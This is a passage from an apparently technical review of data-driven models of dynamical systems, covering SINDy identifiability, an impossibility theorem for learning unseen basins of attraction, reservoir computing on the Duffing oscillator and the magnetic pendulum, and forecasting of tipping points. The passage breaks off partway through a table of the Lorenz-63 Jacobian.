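Göring and colleagues illustrate the condition with a polynomial field that has two cycles, one of which is the unit circle. SINDy recovered the field from a trajectory that contained the inner cycle but not from the circle, although its library contained all the right terms both times. On the circle, x² + y² − 1 is zero, so adding any multiple of it changes nothing. If we substitute x² + y² = 1 into the true equations, which contain terms up to fifth order, they reduce to

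x' = 2y
y' = −2x

Preferring equations with few terms is harmful here, because the wrong equations are much simpler than the true ones. Göring and colleagues remark that sparse regression usually satisfies the uniqueness condition, and they prove that removing functions from the library can always make the solution unique. But that solution may be wrong. If we shorten this library to x and y, only the equations above fit the circle, and they are wrong elsewhere.

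Brunton and colleagues encountered the same problem in a simulated flow past a cylinder, in which vortices break off alternately from the two sides. They described the flow by three numbers, x and y for the oscillating pattern and z for a shift in the average flow. The accepted model has quadratic terms such as xz. In the settled flow, z equals x² + y², so xz has the same value as the cubic expression x(x² + y²), and data from that flow cannot be used to tell them apart. SINDy returned the quadratic terms when its training data included trajectories that start away from the settled flow, but cubic terms when those trajectories were left out.

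Systems with a conserved quantity are harder because each of their trajectories may satisfy an algebraic equation. Göring and colleagues conclude that such systems are not learnable in this sense, but with a finite library this is true only of single trajectories. For example, a frictionless oscillator satisfies x² + y² = 1 on a circle of radius 1 and x² + y² = 4 on a circle of radius 2. The only polynomial of degree three or lower that is zero on both circles is the zero polynomial, so with a cubic library the two trajectories together determine the field.

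### Duffing without the cubic term

With cubic terms in its library, SINDy reconstructed both Duffing basins from data in one of them. When Göring and colleagues left the cubic term out, the inferred field was at best correct locally. No choice of coefficients could have fixed this. Where y = 0, the true force on the mass is x − x³/10, which is zero at three points, but a quadratic expression can be zero at no more than two, so a model with a quadratic library must miss at least one resting point.

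Suppose the data come from small oscillations around the right-hand valley floor, and let u = x − 3.16 be the distance from it. The quadratic that best matches the force there is

−2u − 0.95u²

It has the correct slope and curvature at the valley floor, so forecasts of small oscillations would look good. But it places the ridge between the valleys at x = 1.05 instead of 0. Left of the ridge, the force pushes the mass further left and keeps growing. A mass released at the other valley floor, where it should stay at rest, would accelerate away without limit.

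A missing term often makes the model fit poorly in the training basin, and Göring and colleagues advise treating a poor fit as a strong hint of this. Small oscillations would barely show the misfit, because the force error is only u³/10. More varied data from the same basin can therefore help reveal that a term is missing, even though they can't supply it.

A very large library isn't a reliable solution, because there are then more candidates to tell apart using the data. Brunton and colleagues found this in a linear system with three variables, where x and y spiral inwards while z decays. SINDy identified the equations with candidates up to second or third order, but adding fourth- and fifth-order candidates made the fit ambiguous, because combinations of decaying exponentials can resemble other exponentials. At sixth order the ambiguity would be exact, since z² and (x² + y²)³ decay at the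 same rate.

The positive theorem is therefore most useful where theory already suggests which terms belong in the equations, as in much of chemistry and epidemiology. Göring and colleagues expect polynomial models of the brain or the climate to be convenient simplifications at best.

### The theorem for unrestricted models

The impossibility theorem concerns the class of all vector fields with continuous first derivatives. It assumes that the system is multistable and that its motion on the unseen basins is not topologically transitive. The Duffing system meets the second condition because a mass that spirals towards the valley floor does not visit every region of the basin. Under these assumptions, Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many fields in the class have zero error on the training basins but an error of at least some ε > 0 on the test basins. The problem is therefore not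 strictly learnable, whatever the training loss.

The Duffing system illustrates the proof. Suppose the training data cover the left valley's basin completely. We choose a small disc in the other basin, away from the right-hand valley floor. Inside the disc, we replace the true field with one that points towards the disc's centre, blending the two smoothly near the edge. The new field is identical to the true one throughout the left basin, so no data from there can rule it out. In the right basin, it has an additional attractor, which traps some of the trajectories that reach the valley floor under the true field. Moving the disc's centre gives infinitely many such fields.

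Part of the impossibility theorem follows from the result of Shumaylov and colleagues on continuous fields. Trajectories cannot cross from one basin to another, so a multistable system is never transitive as a whole, and its trajectories cannot determine the field. The theorem also shows that fields fitting the same trajectories can differ in their long-term behaviour, not just in their rates of change at some states.

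The proof guarantees only that the rival models have an error above zero, although Göring and colleagues introduce the theorem by saying that infinitely many models have a very high error. The rival models constructed in the proof keep the true attractor and add a false one. If the disc is tiny, only a thin band of starting states leads to the false attractor.

A different construction does produce a large error. It changes the field only in a tiny disc around the unseen valley floor, so that the mass ends up circling the floor instead of coming to rest. Almost every trajectory in the basin then ends on a cycle, whose largest Lyapunov exponent is zero instead of negative. The topological error in that basin is 100%, but a user who only wants to know which valley the mass ends up in would still get the right answer every time.

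### Training on one basin

Strict learnability fails if a single perfect fit goes wrong, so the theorem cannot be used to estimate how often trained surrogates go wrong. Göring and colleagues investigated this in the experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a piecewise linear recurrent network, a reservoir computer and a neural ODE 50 times each on one Duffing basin, and all three types failed to generalise to the other. The models had between 1,000 and 1,842 trainable parameters each. Each training trajectory had 4,000 points, and the tests started from a grid of 100 states that covered both basins.

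Two further tests rule out network size and lack of data as explanations for the failure. When the training data came from both basins, models of the same three types learned both attractors, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027. Göring and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the recurrent network, training ten models for each amount. The error over both basins fell quickly as they added data from both, but levelled off at a high value when all the data came from one basin.

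The same pattern appeared in a three-variable system similar to Lorenz-63 but with two separate chaotic attractors. None of the three model types generalised from one basin to the other, and the neural ODEs diverged from many starting states. SINDy, given a library containing the correct quadratic terms, identified both basins from a single trajectory in one of them. Data from one basin was thus enough to predict the other, but only for a learner that already knew which terms to consider.

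Another experiment tested whether training would keep a good solution if it started from one. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both Duffing basins and retrained each 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin stayed about the same, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold. They found a similar result in the system with two chaotic attractors and in a six-variable Lorenz-96 system.

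This is stronger evidence than the failure of networks trained from scratch, because it shows that training can move a network away from a solution that generalises even after the network has reached it. The effect is not specific to multistable systems. Neural networks often lose earlier abilities when further training covers only part of the original task, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

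### Why training loses the second basin

Göring and colleagues offer three explanations, all based on the recurrent network.

**A bias towards a single attractor.** Untrained networks with random weights were each run from many starting states to measure how widely the end points were spread. At the small initial weights that researchers normally use, every network had one resting point. Larger weights produced cycles or several attractors, but made the networks almost impossible to train. A typical network therefore starts with one attractor, and training on data from one basin does not push it to develop another.

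This bias can't be the whole explanation, since networks of the same type learn both attractors when trained on data from both. It also doesn't explain the retraining experiment, in which the networks started with two attractors. Göring and colleagues consider the optimisation process more important than the initial weights.

**Generalising solutions as saddle points.** Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, its error on the training data. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one direction for each independent change of the parameters. A saddle point is level, but the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. Göring and colleagues calculated the curvature of the landscape at five of the generalising networks, which had 504 parameters each. They did this first for the loss on both basins and then for the loss on one basin alone:

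| Average number of directions | Loss on both basins | Loss on one basin |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Falling | 150 | 90 |

The networks were at saddle points in both loss landscapes. Göring and colleagues argue that removing the second basin's data makes the saddle less stable, because the loss rises in fewer directions. Training then runs into directions in which the loss is flat or slopes gently downwards.

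The table gives stronger evidence for flat directions than for downward ones. Removing the data increased the number of flat directions by about 70%, while it also reduced the number of downward directions, and even the steepest of these curved downwards very little. Moving along a flat direction barely changes the fit in the first basin, but it can change the dynamics in the second. Some flat directions are harmless, such as those that rescale weights without changing the output, but these exist whichever data the loss includes, so they can't account for the increase.

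The flat directions are also a concrete example of the underdetermination behind the theorem. Moving along any one of them gives models that fit the training basin almost equally well, and choosing between these models requires data from the second basin or an assumption about it.

In many machine learning tasks, solutions in wide valleys of the loss landscape generalise better than those in narrow ones, and gradient-based training tends to find wide valleys. Göring and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on one Duffing basin with networks trained on both. They measured how far they could move the parameters in random directions before the loss on a single shared trajectory rose by 5%. Both groups fitted this trajectory about equally well, but the distance was shorter on average for the networks trained on both basins, so their minima were sharper. If training tends to find wide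 valleys here too, it will tend to miss the solutions that generalise across basins.

This is the least secure explanation. The comparison shows a correlation, and Göring and colleagues acknowledge that some studies dispute the link between width and generalisation. Rescaling the weights can change the width of a valley without changing the network's predictions, so width does not depend only on the learned dynamics. A more direct test would be to train with a method that favours narrow valleys and see whether the second attractor appears more often.

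### How far the theorem reaches

The argument behind the theorem also applies inside the training basin. Real data consist of a few trajectories with gaps between them, and a vector field that fits those trajectories could have a false attractor in one of the gaps. Yet surrogates often predict new trajectories in the training basin well. The existence of incorrect fields that fit the data therefore cannot by itself explain why surrogates succeed there and fail in an unseen basin. The difference must come from which of the possible fits the training method tends to produce.

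The theorem also does not apply literally to every model in the experiments. The neural ODE for the Duffing system used tanh units, which make its vector field analytic. As explained earlier, two analytic fields that match perfectly in one basin must also match in the other. Göring and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering networks in the limit where they can approximate any field. In practice, a trained tanh network can still be wrong in the unseen basin, because training never reduces the error to exactly zero, and a large enough network can approximate a field with a false attractor as closely as we like.

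Experiments are needed to find out which models training tends to produce, and distance from the data only partly explains where those models are accurate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026), a neural ODE learned the motion of a cart with a pole hinged to it. Its error was low in some areas well outside the training region, and points on the same trajectories as the training data tended to have lower errors. An unseen basin can't benefit in this way, because none of its trajectories enter the basin the model has seen.

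A correct assumption can make up for the lack of data from the other basin. In the Duffing system, reversing the signs of x and y reverses the vector field. A model that has this symmetry built in and fits the left basin perfectly must also be right in the other one, because each trajectory there is a trajectory from the left with its signs reversed. The symmetry rules out every rival used in the proof, since each changes the field on one side only. Assuming this symmetry would be harmful in a system whose valleys had different shapes, and data from one valley could not reveal the mistake.

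The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training on one basin is unreliable without such knowledge, but they do not show that every method must fail. Göring and colleagues suggest looking for initial weights and training methods that encourage several attractors, and checking new predictions by experiment. Two years later, Trede and colleagues, from the same research group, still described prediction beyond the observed regimes as essentially unresolved and counted unseen basins among the hard cases.

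The reservoir computer needs a separate explanation, because the account based on gradient descent does not apply to it. It is trained by linear regression, whose loss landscape is bowl-shaped and has no saddle points. Göring and colleagues also started each of its forecasts from a single observation, to treat all three model types equally. Norton and colleagues gave their reservoir computer ten observations, and it did find the unseen Duffing attractor.

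## Reservoir computers that predict basins they never saw

Norton and colleagues' reservoir computer succeeded in the unseen Duffing basin without any equations, symmetries or conservation laws built into it. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the view that a surrogate needs explicit knowledge of the target.

### How a reservoir computer works

The state of a reservoir with N nodes is a list r of N numbers. At each time step the reservoir receives an observation u and updates its state:

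r(t + 1) = tanh(A r(t) + B u(t) + d)

A contains the connections between nodes, B the connections from the input, and d a constant bias for each node. The builder draws all three at random and never changes them. Training and forecasting then take five steps:

1. Feed a training trajectory into the reservoir and record r at every step.
2. Discard the first few states, which still depend on the reservoir's arbitrary starting state.
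3. Find the matrix W for which W r(t) best matches u(t). Since r(t) depends only on observations before time t, this is a forecast one step ahead.
4. To predict a new trajectory, feed in its first few observations, known as the warm-up signal.
5. From then on, use the output W r(t) as the next input, so that the reservoir runs without further data.

The third step uses ridge regression, which minimises

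Σ ‖W r(t) − u(t)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum has an exact formula. To learn from several trajectories, Norton and colleagues passed each one through the reservoir separately and pooled the recorded states in a single regression.

After the warm-up, each node's activity is nearly a fixed function of recent observations. Training the readout therefore amounts to fitting coefficients for a library of N random functions, much as SINDy does for a library of polynomials. The combinations of these functions form a far smaller class than the unrestricted one in the impossibility theorem, but that class is not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

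### Finding the second Duffing valley

Norton and colleagues trained a 75-node reservoir on ten trajectories that all ended in the left-hand valley. The trajectories started with positions and velocities between −10 and 10. Each had 500 points and lasted five time units, about the period of a small oscillation around the valley floor.

The reservoir then received the first ten observations of 36 new trajectories from both basins. It located the unseen attractor and correctly predicted that it was a resting point, not a cycle. Only one of the 36 forecasts ended in the wrong basin. When the reservoir received positions but not velocities, it still predicted most of a grid of 22,500 starting states correctly. The errors were concentrated along the boundary between the basins, where the mass almost stops on the ridge and a tiny error can change which way it falls.

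The reservoir's success depended on how widely the starting states of its training trajectories were spread. Norton and colleagues reduced the half-width of the square of training starts from 10 to 8, 6 and 4, but kept the test square at 10. At 8 and 6, the reservoir still found the second resting point, but some forecasts from the outer part of the test square ended on the wrong attractor or on one that does not exist. At 4, it missed the resting point at x = 3.16 and produced a false attractor near x = 1.11. *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025) studies such "untrained attractors" and compares them to false memories.

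Adding more trajectories from the small square did not solve the problem, but a few from the large square did. When the square's half-width was about 7 or more, reservoirs trained on one basin were as reliable as those trained on both.

The energy of the Duffing mass suggests why. A mass released at rest at x = 10 has E = 200. It crosses the ridge, turns back only near x = −8, and passes through both valleys again before friction traps it. A trajectory that ends in the left valley may therefore have crossed the right valley several times at high speed. It never enters the other basin, because a basin is defined by position and velocity together, but it still provides data on the force in the right valley.

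The main thing missing from the wide training data is slow motion around the right-hand valley floor. The mass can no longer leave that valley once x > 0 and E < 0. These states cover an area of 13.3, or about 3% of the test square, and trajectories from the left basin can pass all around them. With a half-width of 4, the starting energy is at most 8. Some training masses still start on the right and move left fast enough to cross the ridge, but none turns round on the right-hand side.

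The reservoir's task was thus closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when test trajectories started further out than training trajectories, whether the training data came from one basin or both.

### The magnetic pendulum

Norton and colleagues also tried a harder system, in which an iron bob hangs from a long pendulum above three magnets. The magnets form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Gravity pulls the bob towards the centre, friction slows it down, and each magnet attracts it:

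x'' = −ω²x − γx' + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³

The equation for y has the same form. Here xᵢ is the x-coordinate of magnet i and Dᵢ is its distance from the bob. Almost every trajectory ends at one of the magnets, but the bob can first wander erratically among all three, so the basins interleave in an almost fractal pattern.

This time the reservoir had 2,500 nodes and learned from 100 trajectories, all from the basin of one magnet. It received only positions, and its warm-up lasted 100 points, or two time units. It predicted the correct magnet for about 67% of 90,000 starting states. Guessing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the warm-up was correct for 47%, and random guessing would be correct for 33%. Only nine forecasts ended on a false attractor.

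The 67% is an average over all three basins, including the one used for training. The criterion was also lenient, since any forecast that ended within 0.25 of the right magnet counted as correct. At one of the unseen magnets, the reservoir predicted a small cycle instead of a resting point, and those forecasts would fail the stricter test of Göring and colleagues, which distinguishes the two. However, in many of the settings Norton and colleagues tried, reservoirs trained on all three basins were no more accurate, so the missing basins don't seem to be the main source of error.

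### How much the warm-up reveals

A long warm-up could bring the system so close to its attractor that little remains to predict. This can't explain the Duffing result, where the ten observations span only 0.09 time units and give little more than the position and velocity. This problem matters more for the pendulum, where accuracy was 54% with 25 warm-up points, 57% with 50 and 67% with 100. Guessing the nearest magnet is a useful comparison because it uses the bob's position at the end of the same warm-up.

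Zhang and Cornelius (2022) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same pendulum in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*. They trained reservoirs of 300 nodes on a single trajectory and asked them to reproduce that same trajectory. In their main example, the error stayed about as large as the motion itself until the warm-up lasted about six time units. Soon afterwards, the bob no longer had enough energy to leave its magnet, so the forecast added little. Neither careful tuning nor doubling the number of nodes removed the problem.

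Zhang's later paper with Norton used much larger reservoirs that learned from many trajectories. Those reservoirs were useful after two time units, so the method does not always require observing almost the whole approach to the attractor. The failed reservoirs of Göring and colleagues had different training trajectories as well as a shorter warm-up, so we cannot tell from comparing the two studies which difference mattered.

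### Symmetry

The two Duffing valleys are mirror images. If a reservoir's bias d is zero, reversing the signs of its state and input also reverses the sign of its next state, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Any attractor that such a reservoir learns therefore has an inverted copy, which in the Duffing system would be the missing attractor. Herteux and Räth (2020), in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*, call this copy a mirror-attractor and treat it as a defect, because it disrupts predictions of systems without the symmetry.

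Norton and colleagues used a nonzero bias, which breaks the reservoir's exact symmetry. The failure at a half-width of 4 is further evidence against symmetry as the explanation, since a perfectly symmetric reservoir that had learned the left-hand attractor would also have had its mirror image at x = 3.16, however narrow the training data. The pendulum's basins are related by 120-degree rotations. The reservoir did not have that symmetry built in either, and it reproduced the three attractors with unequal accuracy.

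The reservoir may still tend to produce mirror images, though less strongly, because the bias matters less when the inputs are large. A Duffing system with valleys of different depths would better test whether the reservoir can find an unseen attractor without help from symmetry.

### The preference for small weights

Norton and colleagues concede that the vector field in one part of the state space does not determine it elsewhere, so the reservoir needs some inductive bias. They suggest the bias may come from ridge regression. When a readout has more weights than the data can determine, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the regression selects the set with the smallest weights, which may favour simple dynamics.

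Their own reservoirs, however, had far more data points than nodes. The Duffing reservoir had 75 nodes and almost 5,000 data points, and the pendulum reservoir had 2,500 nodes and about 47,500 points. The penalty could still have had an effect, because many nodes respond to the input in similar ways. Some combinations of weights therefore hardly affect the fit, and the penalty keeps them small.

This would make training less likely to produce the rival fields in the impossibility proof. To add a false attractor inside a small disc, the readout would need large weights on broad tanh responses that cancel outside the disc. With only 75 nodes, it may be unable to do so. The explanation is plausible, but Norton and colleagues leave the comparison of different forms of regularisation to future work.

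### Next-generation reservoir computers

In other reservoir computers, the builder's choice of functions decides whether the forecast succeeds. Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021), in *Next generation reservoir computing*, replaced the random network with a list of functions g, computed from the current state and a few past states:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + W g(t)

The list contains a constant, the states and nonlinear functions of them that the builder chooses. Ridge regression again determines W. The method resembles SINDy but keeps all the terms, and it needs only a few observations to start.

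Zhang and Cornelius built different amounts of knowledge about the pendulum into this method. With polynomials up to fifth degree, it fitted the training data very well, but many of its forecasts diverged to infinity. They then tried radial functions with the shape of the magnetic force, placed at random positions, and finally the exact force terms. The table compares the results with those of the random reservoir.

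| Model | Knowledge supplied | Training trajectories | Correct magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reservoir, 25-point warm-up | None | 100, from one basin | 54% |
| Random reservoir, 100-point warm-up | None | 100, from one basin | 67% |
| Next-generation, 1,000 radial functions | Shape of the force | 100, from the whole test region | 53.4% |
| Next-generation, exact terms | Complete force terms | One | 85.0% |
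| Next-generation, exact terms | Complete force terms | Random starts, very short time steps | 98.6% |
| Next-generation, shifted terms | Magnet coordinates wrong by up to 0.01 | 100, from the whole test region | Below 50% |

With the exact terms, one trajectory can be enough to predict all three basins, for the same reason that SINDy succeeded on the Duffing system. Accuracy from a single trajectory rose from 85% to over 98% when the training points were much closer together in time.

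The sensitivity to the magnets' positions is partly specific to this system, because its basin boundaries are almost fractal. Near them, a tiny change in the force can send the bob to another magnet, so even a conventional simulation with slightly misplaced magnets would be wrong there. Zhang and Cornelius therefore also tested a system with simpler basins, the Kuramoto model, which describes a ring of oscillators that pull their neighbours towards the same phase. With nine oscillators, the correct coupling terms gave over 99% accuracy, while polynomials did about as well as chance.

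Sines and cosines of the individual phases also failed, although they seem close to the right terms. The coupling between two oscillators is

sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) = sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ

which contains products of sines and cosines. The list had no such products, so no choice of coefficients could reproduce the coupling.

Including the exact pendulum forces in a next-generation reservoir computer doesn't guarantee stable forecasts. *How more data can hurt* (2024) found that training such a model on more trajectories could suddenly make it unstable, sending every forecast to infinity.

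### Prediction without an explicit prior

Zhang and Cornelius concluded that the reservoir methods they tested could not learn such systems unless the user already had key information about them. The later experiments show that this is too pessimistic for random reservoirs, and that a surrogate does not always need an explicit structural prior to predict an unseen basin. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it shows only that a perfect fit does not guarantee success.

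The reservoir's implicit bias suited the Duffing system and, less reliably, the pendulum. The same reservoir would miss a small extra attractor, like those in the impossibility proof, if no training trajectory came near it. Some systems do have attractors that are easy to miss, such as those studied in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing* (2026), which cannot be found by starting near a resting point. The paper points out that even an exact match on two attractors would not determine the resting points and basins elsewhere.

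A user who can choose the experiments benefits from starting trajectories far from the known attractor and keeping the early motion, which studies of chaotic systems often discard. A user who only has recordings of motion that has settled on one attractor can't do this.

All these experiments used the same equations and parameters in training and testing. *Efficient and Generalizable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Complex Dynamics*, a dissertation that includes the work on unseen basins, treats a change in the equations as a separate and challenging problem. Its method for handling such a change requires a short series of observations from the target and a library of models trained on possibly related systems.

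## Extrapolating a control parameter past a tipping point

A tipping point is a parameter value at which a system's observed behaviour is lost or changes abruptly. In many practical problems, a parameter such as the load on a power grid or the food supply of an ecosystem is drifting, and the user wants to know how much further it can move before it reaches a tipping point. The user has recordings from before that point. The reservoir computers described so far cannot predict a tipping point from these recordings because they have no input for the parameter.

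### Parameter-aware reservoir computing

Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added such an input. In their version, the constant bias of each node becomes a term that depends on the parameter p:

r(t + 1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α tanh(A r(t) + B u(t) + k(p + p₀)c)

Here c is a list of fixed random weights, one for each node. The numbers k and p₀ scale and shift the parameter, and α sets how quickly the nodes respond. The method has four steps:

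1. Record the system at a few parameter values, all before the transition.
2. Feed each recording into the reservoir together with its parameter value, and fit one readout to all of them.
3. Set the parameter input to a new value and let the reservoir run on its own output.
4. Repeat this for a series of values. The first one at which the simulated system collapses is the estimated tipping point.

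A trained reservoir is thus a family of dynamical systems, one for each value of the control parameter p. Training fits the family at a few values of p, and the reservoir's fixed random structure determines how the systems behave beyond those values.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on a model of a food chain with a resource, a consumer and a predator. The control parameter K is the amount of the resource that the environment can support. Below K = 0.99976, the three populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it, they fluctuate in much the same way for a while, and then the predator dies out. At the transition, known as a boundary crisis, the chaotic attractor touches the boundary of its basin, and trajectories can escape.

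The training data came from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Averaged over 500 reservoirs with different random connections, the predicted tipping point was 0.9997 ± 0.0004. The reservoirs also predicted that populations just beyond the tipping point survive for about 1,350 time units on average, compared with a true value of 1,330. Kong and colleagues measured the predicted lifetime 0.0002 beyond the predicted tipping point and the true lifetime 0.0002 beyond the true one, so the comparison excludes any error in locating the tipping point.

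The extrapolation is short. The last training value is 0.00976 below the transition, which is about the spacing between training values. The distance is also close to the spacing in another of their examples, the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity. They trained on 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97, and the attractor disappears at 1.0027. They predicted 1.00 ± 0.01, so the uncertainty is almost a third of the distance extrapolated. Kong and colleagues note that a single reservoir's prediction can be far off and that the error generally grows as the training values move away from the transition.

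The reservoir needs no equations, but the user has to know which parameter is drifting, its value in each recording and the value to test. The user also has to define collapse, for instance as a predator density below 0.01. In these examples, the reservoir received every state variable.

### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

Training does not adjust several of a reservoir's settings, including α, k, p₀ and the strength of its internal connections. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to these settings among the method's main limitations. In a benchmark, researchers can easily use some knowledge of the right answer when choosing the settings.

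Rao, Zhai and Lai (2026), in *RC Prediction*, avoided this in a blind test on the Ikeda map. They tried 600 combinations of settings and kept the one that best reproduced the attractor at the three training values. They also set the threshold for collapse from the training data alone.

The results were less precise than the original ones. In runs of 5,000 steps, half of the 24 reservoirs had collapsed at a parameter value of about 1.010. The corresponding value for the true map is 1.006, slightly above the tipping point because escape can take longer than 5,000 steps. Up to 29% of the reservoirs collapsed just below the tipping point, where the true map never does. Five of the 24 did not collapse at any value up to 1.03.

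The predicted lifetimes were right only in order of magnitude. As the control parameter rose from 1.01 to 1.03, the true mean lifetime fell from 1,690 steps to 230, while the reservoirs' predicted mean fell only from 820 to 710. The reservoirs predicted the collapse but underestimated how much faster it happens further from the transition.

When Rao and colleagues chose the settings using the true map's collapses, the halfway point moved from 1.010 to 1.001. This shift was larger than the error of either version. They recommend reporting the spread over many reservoirs. They also warn that the state a reservoir reaches after collapse is not a prediction of the real system's state, because the training data include no post-collapse states.

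### The same data in a Transformer

In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) gave the same task to Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A Transformer computes the next state from a window of past states, here up to 512, and carries no internal state from step to step. Both kinds of model received the parameter as an input and trained on the same three values of K. Zhai and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind and started each from 20 different stretches of data.

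All the reservoirs predicted a collapse, on average at K = 0.99986. Only 38% of the Transformer runs predicted one, even within a wider search range, and their predictions were near K = 1.15. In the other Transformer runs, the predicted populations kept fluctuating as in the training data. No Transformer predicted a collapse on the Ikeda map, and almost none did on a model of a power grid.

This is a practical case of the underdetermination described earlier. Two models trained at the same parameter values give opposite forecasts, so the difference must come from the models. But the comparison doesn't isolate their implicit biases, because the Transformers also fitted worse. Their error on the food chain at the training values was 0.026, against 0.002 for the reservoirs, even though they had about a thousand times as many trainable weights and far more data.

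Zhai and colleagues suggest that the reservoir succeeds because it is also a dynamical system. When data drive the reservoir, its state becomes a function of the target system's state (generalised synchronisation), and a small change in p shifts that function smoothly. They call this analysis heuristic. Sisodia and Jalan (2025), in *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction*, used the fixed points of the learned map to explain how trained reservoirs correctly predicted crises.

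A boundary crisis may also be a favourable case for extrapolation, because the attractor changes little at the transition and the escape begins at the attractor's edge, close to states that the training data cover. The reservoir has to be accurate in a small region just outside the data, but it does not have to produce a new kind of motion.

### Noise intensity as the parameter

Sometimes training at one value of the control parameter is enough. Akashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *One-shot prediction of noise-induced bifurcations with reservoir computing*, use the intensity of random noise as that parameter. Noise can change the kind of motion a system settles into. The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, cycles through four values at the setting they used, but becomes chaotic when the noise is strong enough. In a map derived from a chemical reaction, noise instead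 turns chaos into more orderly motion.

They assume that the noise is added to the state at each step:

y(t + 1) = f(y(t)) + εv(t + 1)

The unknown function f does not depend on the noise intensity ε. If the noise has zero mean and is independent between steps, regression on enough noisy data recovers f, because the noise averages out. To predict the system's behaviour at another intensity, the user adds noise of that strength to the reservoir's output before feeding it back.

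A reservoir trained on the chaotic, noisy logistic map reproduced the noise-free cycle, and one trained on noise-free data became chaotic at about the same noise intensity as the map itself. In Lorenz-63 at ρ = 20, which has two stable fixed points, increasing noise first produces chaos and then suppresses it. The reservoirs reproduced both changes, although those trained at some noise intensities failed to reconstruct the noise-free dynamics. On the logistic map, training data with a little noise gave better predictions than data with almost none, probably because the noise pushed the trajectories through more of the state space.

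Here, knowing how the parameter enters the equation substitutes for data at more parameter values. The user can remove the noise without knowing its distribution, but to predict the dynamics at a new noise intensity, they must know both the distribution and how the noise acts on the state. Akashi and colleagues lacked this knowledge for a magnetic oscillator in which noise enters through the electric current, so they gave the current to a parameter-aware reservoir. Trained at a noise intensity of 0.891 and tested at 8, the reservoir predicted a wider, irregular motion with nearly the right frequencies, but the attractor's position was slightly off.

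### Forecasting a tipping point without parameter values

In the field, nobody may know which parameter is drifting, let alone its value. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, therefore extrapolate a measure of stability over time:

1. Cut the record into overlapping windows, and train a separate reservoir on each.
2. Find the resting point of each trained reservoir and calculate how quickly small disturbances die out there. This rate is the real part of the dominant eigenvalue, which is negative while the point is stable.
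3. Fit a low-order polynomial to these values over time.
4. Extend the curve to zero. The date at which it gets there is the predicted tipping time.

For cycles and chaotic motion, the approach uses corresponding measures of stability, such as the largest Lyapunov exponent. It needs some noise in the data, because the stability of a resting point can't be inferred if the system never leaves it.

A method that leaves out the parameter still needs an assumption about it. For example, x' = p − x² has a stable resting point at √p, with eigenvalue −2√p. Suppose p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 years, when the resting point disappears. The eigenvalue is −2 at the start and −1.41 after 50 years. A straight line through these two values reaches zero in year 171, and a parabola through the values at years 0, 25 and 50 reaches zero in year 133. The square of the eigenvalue is 4p, which falls linearly,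 so a straight line through the squared values gives the correct year, 100. A user who knows that this type of bifurcation is coming, and that p falls steadily, can choose the right curve. In other types, the eigenvalue itself changes linearly with p.

Li and colleagues applied the method to eight real records, including a power grid failure and a laboratory population of cyanobacteria. Its warnings were the best or nearly the best of the methods compared. The comparison tested whether the measure was closer to its threshold shortly before the transition than earlier, which is easier than predicting when the transition will happen.

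They also estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, might collapse. The trend extrapolated from sea temperature and salinity data for 1900 to 2024 reaches zero around 2064. Using only the estimates from 1996 onwards moves that date to before the middle of the century. Both dates depend on the trend continuing, and nobody can check them yet.

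Some transitions give little warning of this kind. As the heating parameter ρ of Lorenz-63 decreases, the largest Lyapunov exponent stays clearly positive until chaos ends, then drops abruptly. Li and colleagues suggest a warning threshold of about 0.8 here. The exponent is only about 0.9 at ρ = 28, so choosing a useful threshold requires knowing roughly where the drop will start.

The method is also meant for slow drift. Li and colleagues have not validated it for rate-induced tipping, in which a parameter changes too quickly for the system to follow, even though no bifurcation occurs. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) instead trains a model on many simulated transitions of three standard types and applies it to new records. The model remained competitive with other methods on rate-induced tipping, which its training did not include. It predicts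 whether a transition is near but does not simulate what follows.

### Shared weights and a learned feature

To simulate dynamics beyond a transition, a surrogate needs a rule for changing its weights, and the simplest is linear extrapolation. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) fits one reservoir readout to Lorenz-63 at ρ = 23 and another at ρ = 24, where every training trajectory ends on a stable point. Extending the line through the two sets of weights reproduces the stable points and the chaotic dynamics at higher ρ. The user has to assume that equal steps along the line correspond to equal steps in ρ.

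Trede and colleagues also use a straight line, but they let the model learn where each training system lies on it. The weights of the model for system j are

θⱼ = θ_c + lⱼθ_v

All systems share the weights θ_c and θ_v. Each system also has its own number lⱼ, called a feature, which is learned along with the shared weights. The model is not given the control parameter, but in earlier work such features were often almost linear in it. Other methods fit a new system's feature to trajectories from that system. Trede and colleagues extrapolate the feature instead, so they don't need those trajectories.

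Earlier models of this type failed outside their training range, and Trede and colleagues trace this to three differences between the models and typical physical systems. All three concern the Jacobian, the matrix that contains the derivative of each variable's rate of change with respect to each variable. At a resting point, its eigenvalues determine whether small disturbances grow or die out. For Lorenz-63 it is

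| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' | −σ | σ | 0 |
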